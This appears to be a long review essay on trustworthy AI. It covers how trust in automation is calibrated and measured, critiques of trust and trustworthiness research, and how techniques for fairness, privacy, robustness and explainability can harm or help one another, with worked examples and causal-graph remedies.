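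### Matching trust to capability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) starts from accidents in which people trusted machines too much. Pilots failed to take over from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice a fault in the navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also trust machines too little, as in some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Designers should therefore aim for trust that matches what the machine can do, which may mean that people trust it less than they do now.

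Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. A person's beliefs about a machine shape her attitude, the attitude shapes her intentions, and the intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because she has no time to switch it on or is confident that she can do the job herself.

They describe the match between trust and capability in three ways. Calibration is whether the level of trust is right, too high (overtrust) or too low (distrust). Resolution is how well trust tracks differences in capability. If a program's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% but its users' trust rises only from 70 to 74 on a 100-point scale, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A doctor with highly specific trust might accept a program's advice on common skin cancers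 but check its advice on rare ones.

Lee and See also adapt the three qualities from Mayer and colleagues to machines.

| Quality of a person | Basis of trust in a machine | Question a doctor might ask about a diagnostic program |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | How often has it been right? |
| Integrity | Process | Does its method suit this patient? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Did its designers intend it for this use? |

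Trust that has only one basis is fragile. A doctor who knows only that a program has a good record may abandon it after one bad error. If the doctor also understands the program's method, they may see why the error happened and keep using it for other cases.

One limitation of this model is that it judges a machine by whether it helps the operator reach her goals. In a chart of calibration, Lee and See label the capability axis "trustworthiness". But a loan model can serve a loan officer well while treating minority applicants unfairly. Her trust would match the loan model's capability, but the model would still lack fairness, one of the main properties on the European and US lists. Calibrating trust to capability therefore addresses accuracy and reliability much better than fairness or privacy, which often protect people who never operate the system.

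### Is "trust" just a convenient word?

A co-citation map shows which works researchers cite, but not whether they use the ideas. To check, Benk and colleagues read 128 of the most cited articles in their collection, five to ten from each discipline. Of these, 56 (43.8%) apply no theoretical model of trust. Another 38 extend a theoretical model, often a general model of why people adopt new tools, to include trust in technology. Only six contain hypotheses about trust in AI derived from a theory of trust. Authors often cite the famous models when defining trust in the introduction but do not return to them.

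The methods have similar weaknesses. Of the 128 articles, 108 report a single study, and 88 measure trust only once. A single measurement can't show how trust falls after an error or whether it recovers. In 35 articles, the researchers wrote some of their own questions. Standardized questionnaires are more common, but the most popular one, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, appears in only 17 articles. They built it from students' ratings of words related to trust and did not validate it. The original scores trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but the developers of a German translation recommend scoring them separately, so results in the two languages are hard to compare.

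The most cited article, with 9,120 citations, introduced LIME. It asked participants whether they would trust a model's prediction, or which of several models they would choose, without defining trust. Benk and colleagues ask whether "trust" is simply a convenient word for whatever a study measures.

This is one of three issues they think researchers overlook, and geography is another. Authors in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom wrote more than 56% of the articles, and 80.5% come from the Global North. If people in Brazil or India have different reasons for trusting AI, most of this research will miss those reasons.

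The remaining issue is that researchers move from robots to self-driving cars to chatbots before they have understood trust in any one of them, and a model of trust designed for autopilots may not fit a chatbot. Benk and colleagues recommend theories for particular kinds of system, series of studies rather than single ones, and standard measures that researchers can use in different countries.

These recommendations can conflict, because a theory made for one kind of system tends to come with its own questionnaire. Each new scale may suit its subject better than an old one but make results harder to compare. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) adds a scale for a country and technology that researchers have neglected. It also lists other recent scales, including one for chatbots whose eight components include competence, attachment, faith and institutional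 credibility. A high score on that scale could mean that users think a chatbot is competent or that they have become fond of it.

The 128 articles probably make current practice look worse than it is, because older articles have had more time to collect citations. They are more useful for showing what researchers measure alongside trust. Human performance is the most common variable, measured in 33 articles, while 10 measure people's perceptions of qualities such as transparency and explainability. Benk and colleagues do not list fairness or robustness among the variables. This is consistent with the complaint that researchers study the properties one at a time, though it is odd to count trust as one of those properties, because trust belongs to the user.

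### From 235 papers on trustworthiness to 43

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, by Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, is about the qualities that would justify people's trust in AI, rather than the trust itself. It is a scoping review of papers from FAccT and AIES, another conference on AI and ethics. The reviewers collected every paper from 2018 to 2025 that uses the word "trustworthiness" outside its reference list, except those from AIES 2025, which were not yet available. After dropping six extended abstracts, they had 235 papers.

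They then excluded 25 papers that were surveys or that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling trustworthiness. They removed another 167 that contributed too little to understanding a system's trustworthiness. This left 43 papers, 31 from FAccT and 12 from AIES.

The last step removed most of the papers and required the most judgement, since many authors mention trustworthiness without making it their main subject. Three reviewers then independently classified a quarter of the remaining papers. Their agreement was 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 after they discussed their differences and revised their classifications, so the higher figure doesn't show how well independent readers would agree.

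Mehrotra and colleagues found seven themes in how the 43 papers define or describe trustworthiness.

| Theme | Papers |
|---|---|
| Transparency as a foundation | 11 |
| Ethical considerations, including fairness | 9 |
| Established definitions (Mayer, Lee and See, NIST, ISO) | 9 |
| Effects on society, regulation and accountability for harm | 7 |
| Benchmarks, audits and compliance | 4 |
| Human-like qualities that people see in AI | 3 |
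| Reliability and technical robustness | 3 |

The numbers add up to 46 because some papers have more than one theme. The themes also overlap in meaning. Most describe what trustworthiness consists of, but "established definitions" describes where an idea came from, so a paper that borrows from Mayer and colleagues may also be about transparency.

Mehrotra and colleagues see a tension between transparency and technical robustness as foundations for trust. Depending on the view, people should trust a system because they can see how it works or because it has proved reliable, even if nobody can see inside. A hospital that relies on robustness could approve a black box program after extensive testing, while one that relies on transparency could reject it.

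The reviewers also counted trustworthiness properties using an ISO standard. Transparency appears in 21 of the 43 papers, explainability and accountability in 12 each, robustness in 4, and safety and reliability in 3 each. Keyword counts across all AI papers give a very different order, with reliability common and accountability rare. The choice of conferences explains much of the difference, since FAccT has accountability and transparency in its name and researchers who study adversarial attacks mostly publish elsewhere.

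Of the 43 papers, 39 name more than one value that an AI system should serve, most often transparency (26 papers), fairness (19) or accountability (12). But a paper can name both fairness and transparency as aims and then test for only one of them, or neither.

The reviewers found no explicit verification or validation in 34 of the 43 papers (79%, though their discussion says "nearly half"). Verification means checking with objective evidence that a system has the properties claimed for it, and validation means confirming this in real use. The other nine papers worked in controlled settings, so they are not evidence of how systems behave in varied real conditions.

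### A map that separates explanations from fairness

Mehrotra and colleagues also sorted all 235 papers by topic into four groups, using a program that compared the texts with a language model.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Transparency and accountability | 85 |
| Explanations and human decisions | 72 |
| Fairness and bias | 49 |
| Ethics and norms | 29 |

On the map, the groups for fairness, transparency and ethics are fairly close together, and explanations are further away. This suggests that researchers who write about explaining AI use a different vocabulary, even at conferences they share with fairness researchers. One likely reason is that many researchers on explanation run experiments on how people make decisions. The map separates explanations from transparency, whereas the European guidelines treat explainability as part of transparency.

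The map is weaker evidence about whether researchers study the properties together, because each paper belongs to only one group, as in CSET's Map of Science. To draw the map, the program also had to reduce many dimensions to two, which distorts distances. The reviewers read the map inconsistently. They describe fairness and ethics as relatively close, but then cite the "considerable distance" between them as a sign that papers emphasize one and neglect the other.

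### What each kind of study can show

Mehrotra and colleagues' main criticism of the field's methods is that researchers confuse measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Of the 43 papers, 11 use interviews, surveys or similar assessments, 9 use technical measures such as precision, 7 record whether people rely on a system, and 3 use rating scales. Interviews, scales and records of reliance are mostly about people, while technical measures are about the system.

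Suppose a hospital replaces a program that screens X-rays with a new version, and researchers compare the two. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Recommendations that doctors followed | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy on test cases | 82% | 91% |
| Accuracy gap between groups of patients | 15 points | 4 points |

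A researcher who has only the questionnaire can conclude that doctors trust the new version less, but not that the new version is worse, since it might display more of its uncertainty.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. For example, a hospital might make doctors justify in writing every AI recommendation they reject. A researcher who only watched the doctors could then find no change in reliance, even if they had come to trust the system less.

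An engineer with only the test results can conclude that the new version is more accurate and has a smaller gap on these cases, but not that doctors will make better decisions with it, because they may ignore it when it is right.

With all four measures, the researchers can say that trust fell while the program became more trustworthy in two respects, but not whether 4.8 is the right amount of trust. Lee and See's idea of calibration requires trust and capability to be on a common scale, and Mehrotra and colleagues note that there is no correct way to convert an accuracy or explainability score into an amount of trustworthiness. Researchers can instead compare the direction of changes in trust and trustworthiness, or check case by case whether doctors follow good advice and reject bad advice.

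General attitudes can also be a poor guide to behavior. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more trusting group detected 53.4% of its failures and the less trusting group only 18.7%, the opposite of what would be expected if more trusting people were more careless.

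Part of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. Mayer and colleagues use ability, benevolence and integrity to describe what people perceive in others. Mehrotra and colleagues cite the same three qualities as examples of "actual trustworthiness", which may differ from what people perceive. A researcher who asks users whether a chatbot has integrity can therefore seem to be measuring the chatbot rather than users' perceptions of it.

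The review also repeats some of this confusion in its own count. Five of the nine papers that it credits with verification or validation use surveys. In one, Pareek and colleagues studied how 300 people gained, lost and regained trust while an AI system helped them make decisions. That is a good way to study trust, but it does not verify that a system is reliable or fair.

Explainability is a partial exception, because it is defined by what people can understand. For example, a test of whether users can predict what a system will do next provides evidence about the explanations as well as the users.

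### Is the research too technical?

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that research on trustworthy AI is too technical. They say it focuses on attributes such as accuracy, reliability, robustness and fairness, and neglects who decides what counts as trustworthy, whose harms matter and how companies and regulators behave. They also worry that researchers treat regulations as a checklist, which could help a company meet formal requirements without deserving more trust. They propose involving more people in setting the criteria. For example, patients from underserved communities would help define what "trustworthy" means for a medical screening program. Doctors in a rural clinic might care most about whether the program works without an internet connection.

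Their own counts do not fit this criticism well. Robustness appears in 4 papers and reliability in 3. The themes of ethics and effects on society together have 16 entries, compared with 3 for reliability and technical robustness. Interviews and surveys are more common than technical measures, and a third of the papers are normative rather than empirical.

The choice of conferences makes it even harder to draw a general conclusion. Both were founded to bring computer scientists together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, so they are a poor sample of AI research as a whole. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge this and propose extending the review to the main machine learning conferences, which may well be more technical.

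The reviewers also searched for a single keyword, "trustworthiness", so they would have missed a paper on how a welfare office uses an algorithm to deny benefits if it discussed power and accountability at length without using that word. They excluded surveys and papers that discuss trustworthiness in theory without a way to measure or apply it. Some philosophical papers were included because they define or model trustworthiness, but the rules still favour measurement over social criticism. A shortage of social criticism among the 43 papers therefore partly results from how the reviewers chose them.

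Another of their findings seems to support the criticism more directly. In 32 of the 43 papers, the values a system was meant to serve did not translate directly into results. The most common reason, in 10 papers, was that a system did not fit its social setting. But they define realized values as outcomes observed in practice, and few of the papers contain such observations, so the gaps in many of the 32 papers probably rest on arguments about what could go wrong.

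The criticism is more convincing when it concerns how researchers study a social question. One of the 43 papers, by Schoeffer and colleagues, tested whether explanations help people judge the fairness of automated loan decisions. Mehrotra and colleagues object that what satisfies participants in a controlled experiment may not be enough for someone who has been refused a loan and wants to do something about it. Counting keywords would not reveal this problem, because the paper is about both fairness and explanation.

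Mehrotra and colleagues make a similar point about the signals people use to decide how far to trust a product. A company that sells a screening program profits when doctors trust it too much, and has little reason to advertise cases where the program performs badly. Some researchers propose rules for good signals but assume that developers will make them honest. A more precise measure of trustworthiness would not change the company's incentive, so Mehrotra and colleagues want assessments to cover corporate governance and regulation as well as the model.

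## Reviews of conflicts between pairs of properties

Improving one property of a model may damage another. Liu and colleagues listed a few such conflicts in 2021, and later reviewers have collected many more. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) covers all ten pairs of five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (measuring how unsure a model is of each answer).

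### One technique for each property

Cresswell wrote a position paper and mostly keeps to one technique per property.

| Property | Technique | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Reducing the accuracy gap | Rebalances data, changes training or adjusts decisions by group |
| Privacy | Private training | Limits and blurs the influence of each training record |
| Robustness | Adversarial training | Trains the model on altered inputs |
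| Explainability | LIME and similar methods | Estimate which features mattered for one prediction |
| Uncertainty | Conformal prediction | Gives a list of possible answers instead of one |

In conformal prediction, a developer chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and sets a threshold using examples the model was not trained on. The program then lists every diagnosis that passes the threshold. For patients similar to those in the examples, the list will include the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. A longer list means the prediction is less certain.

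For each pair, Cresswell asks how a technique for either property can harm the other, which gives 20 directions. Cresswell acknowledges that some interactions are helpful but leaves them out, taking "a risk management viewpoint". This makes sense for a list of warnings, because a bank loses little by checking for a conflict that never appears. But without the helpful interactions, readers can't use the list to judge whether harmful ones are more common.

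Cresswell still concludes that harmful interactions are "commonplace and pervasive", because just a few techniques produced examples in every direction. This argument is weak because Cresswell limited the techniques but not the datasets, settings or measures, so one bad result among many good ones can put a pair on the list.

The claim to have covered every direction is also slightly wrong. For fairness and explainability, Cresswell argues only that explanations can harm fairness, so the review covers 19 of the 20 directions. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) show how fairness can harm explainability in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy. They note that some fairness methods replace meaningful inputs with abstract ones. For example, if a bank converts income and debts into numbers that don't reveal an applicant's group,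 telling her that "input 7" lowered her score doesn't help her understand why.

In at least four of the 19 directions, the technique adds an output that lacks the other property but does not damage that property in the model. For example, an attacker can alter an input so that its explanation changes greatly while the prediction stays the same. The explanation is fragile, but adding it does not make the model less robust.

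Cresswell repeats the complaint that researchers pick one or two properties and rarely consider the rest, but does not count how often this happens. The review cites dozens of papers that examined two properties together and only three that examined more than two.

### How adversarial training widens accuracy gaps

Adversarial training can make a model more accurate on one class of inputs and less accurate on another. The 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, which both general surveys relied on, explains this with a mathematical model of two classes, one more varied than the other. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) reuses this mathematical model.

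Suppose a program gives each image a single score, and the two classes are equally common. Scores average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the compact class, and +1 with a standard deviation of 1 in the varied class. The program makes the fewest errors if it assigns every image that scores above −0.17 to the varied class and the rest to the compact class.

If an attacker can shift any score by 0.5 towards the other class, many scores in the compact class cross the cut-off because they are tightly packed. Raising the cut-off protects more of these images than it misclassifies in the varied class, where scores are more spread out. The best cut-off under this attack is +0.12.

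| | Ordinary cut-off (−0.17) | Robust cut-off (+0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the compact class | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy on the varied class | 88% | 81% |
| Gap | 7 points | 18 points |
| Average accuracy under attack | 75% | 77% |

The first three rows are for unaltered images. The robust cut-off gains 2 points under attack and more than doubles the gap between the classes. In Bu and Zhang's formula, the best cut-off moves further as the attack gets stronger.

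Real images show a similar pattern. In *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers* (2021), Benz and colleagues report that accuracy differs between classes even when the training data are balanced, and that the differences are larger after adversarial training. They tried to correct this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, by changing how much each class's errors counted in training. The correction made the classes more equal, but it reduced accuracy in ordinary training and robustness in adversarial training. They call this a triangular trade-off.

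Li and Li's survey of the triangle appeared in the second half of the *ACM Computing Surveys* special issue. According to the editors' *Introduction to Special Issue on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (Part II)* (2025), the survey covers the origins of the trade-offs and the factors that influence them. It is the only one of the 14 surveys in that half that the editors describe as a study of trade-offs, although several others cover more than one property.

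A gap in accuracy between classes is not the same as unfairness to people. For example, nobody is treated unfairly if a program recognizes ships better than cats. In a loan model, the classes are people who would repay and people who would default, and every ethnic group includes both. Adversarial training may still widen the gap between groups, for example if one group's records are more varied, but researchers have to test this on data about people. Cresswell cites a study of accuracy by class as evidence about fairness, as do Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) in *Implementing Responsible AI*.

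Making a model fairer can make it easier to attack. Cresswell cites Tran and colleagues, who found that fairness methods can move the boundary between classes closer to the training examples, so an attacker needs a smaller change to push an example across. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, warn that a seemingly fair model can treat groups very differently after changes to its inputs that are too small to notice, a problem that fairness tests on unaltered data alone would miss.

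### How private training weakens small groups

The usual standard for private training is differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person's record, and let M be the training procedure. For every set S of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A small ε means that adding or removing one person hardly changes the chance of any result. The number δ allows a small probability that this guarantee fails.

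Developers usually meet this standard by changing how they train the model. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that example. Examples that the model gets badly wrong tend to have large gradients. Private training clips these gradients, shrinking any larger than a limit C down to size C, and then adds random noise in proportion to C before updating the model.

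Suppose a batch contains nine examples from a large group, with gradients of size 1, and one from a small group, with a gradient of size 5.

| Clipping limit | Small group's share of the total size |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| 2 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| 1 | 1 of 10 (10%) |

With a clipping limit of 1, the small group's influence falls to its share of the examples. Ordinary training gives extra weight to people the model serves badly, and clipping removes that extra weight. A limit of 5 would restore the group's influence to 36%, but would require five times as much noise.

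Ferry and colleagues describe experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who compared private and ordinary training on several image and language tasks. Private training reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups, such as darker-skinned people in face recognition. The classes that started with the lowest accuracy lost the most. Other researchers found larger losses for small groups when classifying X-rays and predicting deaths in hospital, and some found a disparity even with slightly unbalanced data and weak privacy guarantees.

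The size of the harm depends on the method. One alternative to clipping is to train many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, add noise to their votes and train a final model on the results. Researchers found that this caused smaller disparities than clipping at similar levels of privacy. Developers can also set a separate clipping limit for each group, but they then need to know each person's group, which is often private. According to a theoretical result that Ferry and colleagues cite, the loss of fairness is bounded and shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

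Privacy noise can benefit small groups. In a study of funding for US school districts, noise added to census data tended to give small districts too much money and large ones too little. One reason is that officials can't use negative counts. Suppose a district has one eligible child and the noise is equally likely to add or subtract three. The published count is either 4 or −2, and officials change −2 to 0. The average is then 2, twice the true number.

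A stricter conflict follows from the definitions. Liu and colleagues described exact fairness and strict privacy as unlikely to be compatible, and Ferry and colleagues outline a proof for the case where δ is zero:

1. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time. If private training has some chance of producing a certain model from one dataset, it must therefore have some chance of producing it from every dataset.
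2. A training method that guarantees fairness must never produce a model that is unfair on the data it was given.
3. Any model that gives different answers to different people is unfair on some possible dataset. The method can't produce it from that dataset, so it can't produce it from any other.

The only models that satisfy both properties give everyone the same answer, for example by approving every loan. Allowing a small amount of unfairness does not solve the problem if the method must always stay within that amount. Developers can avoid this by accepting a method that is approximately fair with high probability, and Ferry and colleagues describe several.

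### How explanations fail some groups or hide discrimination

The simple model that LIME fits near a single input may match the real model better for some groups than for others. In a hypothetical example, the simple model agrees with a bank's real model on 95% of cases similar to applicants in group A, but only 75% of those similar to applicants in group B. If a loan officer uses the explanations to tell people what to change before they apply again, applicants in group B who follow the advice will be refused more often than those in group A, even if the bank's original decisions were fair.

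Ferry and colleagues report two sets of experiments on whether the quality of explanations differs between groups. Dai and colleagues compared several qualities, including fidelity and stability, and found that minority groups often received worse explanations. The difference depended on both the model and the explanation method. Another team found significant differences in fidelity between groups in finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. They suggest that robustness techniques can reduce these differences, in which case robustness would improve both fairness and explainability.

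Counterfactual explanations can give accurate advice that is harder for some people to follow than for others. One applicant might need to pay off a small debt, while another might need to double her income. Researchers have found that some methods consistently recommend more demanding changes to certain groups, and have proposed ways to equalize the effort required.

Explanations can also hide the use of a protected attribute such as race. Ferry and colleagues describe how a dishonest bank could exploit methods that make altered copies of an application and record the model's answers:

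1. The bank trains a second program to recognize the altered copies, which often look unlike real applications.
2. When a real application arrives, the bank uses a model that discriminates by race.
3. When an altered copy arrives, the bank uses a harmless model based on income.
4. The explanation method sees only the harmless model's answers and reports that income decides.

An explanation can hide a model's use of race if race is closely correlated with another feature, such as postal code. The explanation may name only the postal code and still match the model's decisions well. In a user study, misleading explanations of this kind increased people's trust in an untrustworthy model.

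In these examples, the harm comes from what people do with the explanation, such as giving bad advice or approving a model they should have rejected, so testing the model alone can't detect the harm.

### The rise from 19% to 95%

In a review that covers privacy and robustness, Cresswell says that private training raised the success rate of membership inference attacks from 19% to 95%. An attacker uses them to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The increase is surprising because private training is a standard defence against these attacks.

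The figure comes from *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, in which Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) altered images of handwritten digits to make models misread them. It is therefore about robustness, and Cresswell names the wrong kind of attack.

Boenisch and colleagues trained two small neural networks with and without privacy. For each experiment, they took 1,000 test images that the model had classified correctly. The table shows how often the Boundary Attack succeeded on one of the networks, for total changes of size 1 and 2. This attack starts with a misclassified image and moves it step by step towards the original test image while keeping it misclassified.

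| Training | Fooled at size 1 | Fooled at size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Private, noise 1.3, clipping limit 1 | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| Private, noise 1.3, clipping limit 3 | 26.6% | 77.6% |
| Private, noise 1.3, clipping limit 5 | 51.3% | 94.2% |
| Private, noise 1.3, clipping limit 10 | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| Private, noise 2, clipping limit 5 | 95.3% | 99.7% |

The 95.3% in the last row is an extreme case. With a clipping limit of 1, the private model was only slightly easier to fool than the ordinary one at size 1, and harder to fool at size 2. But on the second network, every private model was easier to fool at size 1, at rates of 36% to 92% compared with 27.5% for ordinary training.

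Boenisch and colleagues chose the setting in the last row to demonstrate gradient masking. Many attacks use a model's gradients to find the most damaging change to an image. In this model, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large, so these attacks made little progress and the model looked robust. The Boundary Attack still worked because it needs only the model's answers. A researcher who used only gradient-based attacks could have wrongly concluded that privacy had improved robustness.

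Bu and Zhang reached the opposite conclusion using photographs from CIFAR-10. Under one attack, their private model classified 72% of the images correctly, 9 percentage points more than a non-private model. Under another, a private model first trained on public images classified 69% correctly, 16 points more than its non-private counterpart. They used a fairly strong privacy guarantee (ε = 2).

Their results depend heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In one experiment, they trained private and ordinary models at eight learning rates each and attacked them with a gradient-based method. The table compares accuracy under attack for two ways of choosing the rate.

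| Learning rate chosen for | Private | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on unaltered images | 27% | 56% |
| Highest accuracy under attack | 81% | 80% |

Privacy would lower robustness by 29 points if a developer chose the rate only for accuracy on unaltered images. Choosing the rate for robustness would avoid this loss, but the private model would be about 5 points less accurate on unaltered images.

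The two papers' results are more consistent than their conclusions. Boenisch and colleagues found the worst robustness with high clipping limits, and Bu and Zhang recommend low ones. Both papers therefore suggest that developers can often avoid the conflict by choosing the right settings.

Bu and Zhang do not study fairness, but their explanation also has an implication for it. In their mathematical model, clipping moves the cut-off towards the varied class, as adversarial training does. This shift makes the private model more robust and reduces its accuracy on that class.

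### Reviews that include helpful interactions

Sanderson and colleagues discuss ten interactions among accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. They chose these properties partly because research on their interactions was available. Some of the interactions are helpful, although the paper's title refers to tensions and trade-offs. Four of the ten involve accuracy, which Cresswell treats as part of a model's usefulness rather than as a property of trustworthy AI. One of the ten involves three properties, because revealing how a system works can harm both privacy and robustness.

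They cover 11 of the 15 possible pairs of properties. Three of the four missing pairs combine explainability with fairness, privacy or robustness. Ferry and colleagues cover two of those three and, unlike Cresswell, look for ways one property can help another as well as harm it. The reviews reach different conclusions about the same pairs.

| Pair | Cresswell | Sanderson and colleagues | Ferry and colleagues |
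|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and privacy | Harm | Help | Not covered |
| Robustness and fairness | Harm | Both | Not covered |
| Fairness and privacy | Harm | Mostly harm | Both |
| Fairness and explainability | Harm | Not covered | Both |
| Privacy and explainability | Harm | Not covered | Both |

The reviews disagree about robustness and privacy because they cite different evidence. Sanderson and colleagues cite methods designed to provide both properties at once. Cresswell cites studies in which researchers applied a technique for one property and measured the other. In one such study, Song and colleagues tested six defences against altered inputs, and all six made membership inference easier. Both conclusions can be right, because a method designed for both properties can succeed even if two existing techniques conflict.

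Robustness can directly improve fairness when a model learns to resist changes that involve a protected group. Suppose a program that detects abusive comments gives a higher abuse score to "my neighbour is gay" than to "my neighbour is tall". A developer can train it to keep the score the same when one word replaces the other, which makes it more robust to that substitution and fairer to gay people. Sanderson and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods improved fairness between groups and between individuals.

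*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 380 papers, covers research on using explanations to make models more robust and on the trade-offs that robustness methods cause for fairness and explainability. The search terms included "explainability" and "transparency" but not "fairness" or "privacy", so the review may omit some papers on how robustness affects fairness or privacy.

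Fairness and privacy can also support each other. Ferry and colleagues describe a program that scores applicants, for instance for a grant, and has to select a fixed number of them. It draws applicants at random, with better chances for higher scores, instead of always taking the highest scorers. The randomness protects privacy and gives members of a lower-scoring group a chance they would not otherwise have. Under some conditions, the selection becomes perfectly fair by one common measure.

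Explanations help people find unfairness, and enforcing fairness can produce a simpler model that is easier to explain. Ferry and colleagues add that fairness constraints can reduce overfitting. This seems to conflict with Sanderson and colleagues' claim that adding fairness never improves accuracy, because reducing overfitting often makes a model more accurate on new data.

### What decides the direction

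Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, another review with that short title, propose that most of these side effects come from overfitting and memorization. They measure overfitting as the difference between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. Memorization concerns a single record:

memorization = P(correct if the record is in the training data) − P(correct if it is left out).

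Suppose a model correctly diagnoses a patient who has a rare disease 95% of the time if its training data included her record, and 20% of the time if it did not. The memorization of her record is the difference, 0.75. An attacker who sees the model diagnose her confidently can guess that the hospital used her record to train it.

The influence of rare cases on a model helps explain why fairness and privacy conflict in both directions. Training for fairness gives more weight to patients whose cases are rare, so the model memorizes more about them and an attacker learns more. Private training limits the influence of each patient's record, so the attacker learns less, but the model also gets worse at recognizing rare cases.

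A fairness method can appear to help privacy in one test and harm it in another. Cresswell reports that fairness methods can protect against standard membership inference attacks, because the model behaves more similarly across groups, but that the same methods make people more vulnerable to attacks that take their group into account. Overfitting may fall for the population as a whole while memorization rises for a small group.

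Sanderson and colleagues say that adversarial training can raise accuracy when the training set is small, because it reduces overfitting. With a large set, there is less overfitting to reduce, and accuracy usually falls. This may partly explain why the two general surveys disagree about whether adversarial training causes or prevents overfitting.

The effect of adversarial training on explainability can also depend on the type of data. Adversarial training often leads image models to rely on features that people can recognize, which makes the models easier to explain. Cresswell notes that this benefit does not extend to some other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

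Some types of explanation reveal more about the training data than others. Ferry and colleagues describe a study in which gradient-based explanations revealed whether a record was in the training data, because they varied less for records the model had seen. Explanations based on altered copies of the input better resisted attempts to infer this. The riskiest explanations showed users the training records that had most influenced a prediction, and attackers used them to recover large parts of some datasets.

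Duddu and colleagues used their framework to predict two previously untested interactions, and confirmed both in experiments. They also list other factors that affect memorization, such as model size, the number of rare cases and how close the training examples are to the boundary between classes. According to *Amulet* (2025), which describes software for testing such interactions, researchers have not yet evaluated these factors comprehensively. A developer can therefore use the framework to decide what to test, but not to calculate how large a side effect will be.

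Cresswell advises developers to rank the properties by importance before they start, and to measure all of them each time they add a technique. For example, a bank that adds private training to its loan model would measure accuracy gaps, resistance to altered applications and the fidelity of explanations with and without private training. It should compare them using the clipping limit and learning rate it plans to use, since either can change how much robustness the model loses.

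## Work that treats several properties together

Researchers found most of the conflicts between properties by applying a technique for one property and measuring another. Developers can also plan for several properties from the start, either by deciding which information a model may use or by setting a limit for each property and looking for the most accurate model within those limits.

### Properties as demands for stability

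Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that four properties have a common form, because each requires a model's behavior to stay the same when something else changes. In an earlier paper, *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025), the same group also object that researchers often pursue these goals in isolation.

In the table, f is the model, X its input, Y the true outcome and L the error. M is the training procedure, and D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, as in differential privacy.

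| Property | What changes | What should stay the same | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The protected group A | The share of favourable decisions | P(f(X) = 1) is equal for A = 0 and A = 1 |
| Privacy | One record in the training data | The result of training | M(D) ≈ M(D′) |
| Robustness | The environment e, such as the hospital | The model's performance | Average of L(f(X), Y) ≤ c in every e |
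| Explainability | Details that should not matter | The prediction | f(x) = f(x′) for irrelevant changes |

The fairness row shows demographic parity, but equalized odds also fits the scheme. Explainability also requires the model to respond predictably to relevant changes. For example, a loan score should stay the same if an applicant changes her phone number and rise if she pays off a debt. Robustness here means coping with new conditions rather than deliberate attacks, so the scheme doesn't directly cover the harm that adversarial training can do to fairness.

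The demands for stability conflict only when the model also has to be useful, because each demand removes information that could make its predictions more accurate. A model that refuses every loan is useless, but it satisfies fairness and privacy perfectly, and new conditions never alter its decisions. In a model that has to predict well, adding noise to every feature to protect privacy tends to hurt small groups most, as private training does. The noise also obscures the relationship between the features and the outcome, which makes predictions harder to explain.

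Binkyte and colleagues attribute such conflicts to enforcing a requirement on every correlation in the data. They propose enforcing it on only some correlations, chosen using a causal graph.

### Which influences to block

Binkyte and colleagues draw a causal graph for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences.

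| Path | Meaning | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Age → lab results → readmission | Age affects health | Keep |
| Age → readmission | Age counts in itself | Block |
| Age → insurance → readmission | Insurance stands in for age | Block |
| Hospital → readmission | Hospitals have different policies | Keep |
| Hospital → image artifact | Equipment leaves marks that have no effect on patients | Ignore |

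In this example's equations, moving a patient from one age group to the other adds 0.2 to her risk score directly, an average of 1.2 through her lab results (0.8 × 1.5), and up to 1.5 through her insurance. A general fairness rule that requires the same average prediction for both age groups has to cancel all three effects, including the 1.2 that reflects health. With the graph, a developer can remove the direct and insurance effects and keep the effect through lab results.

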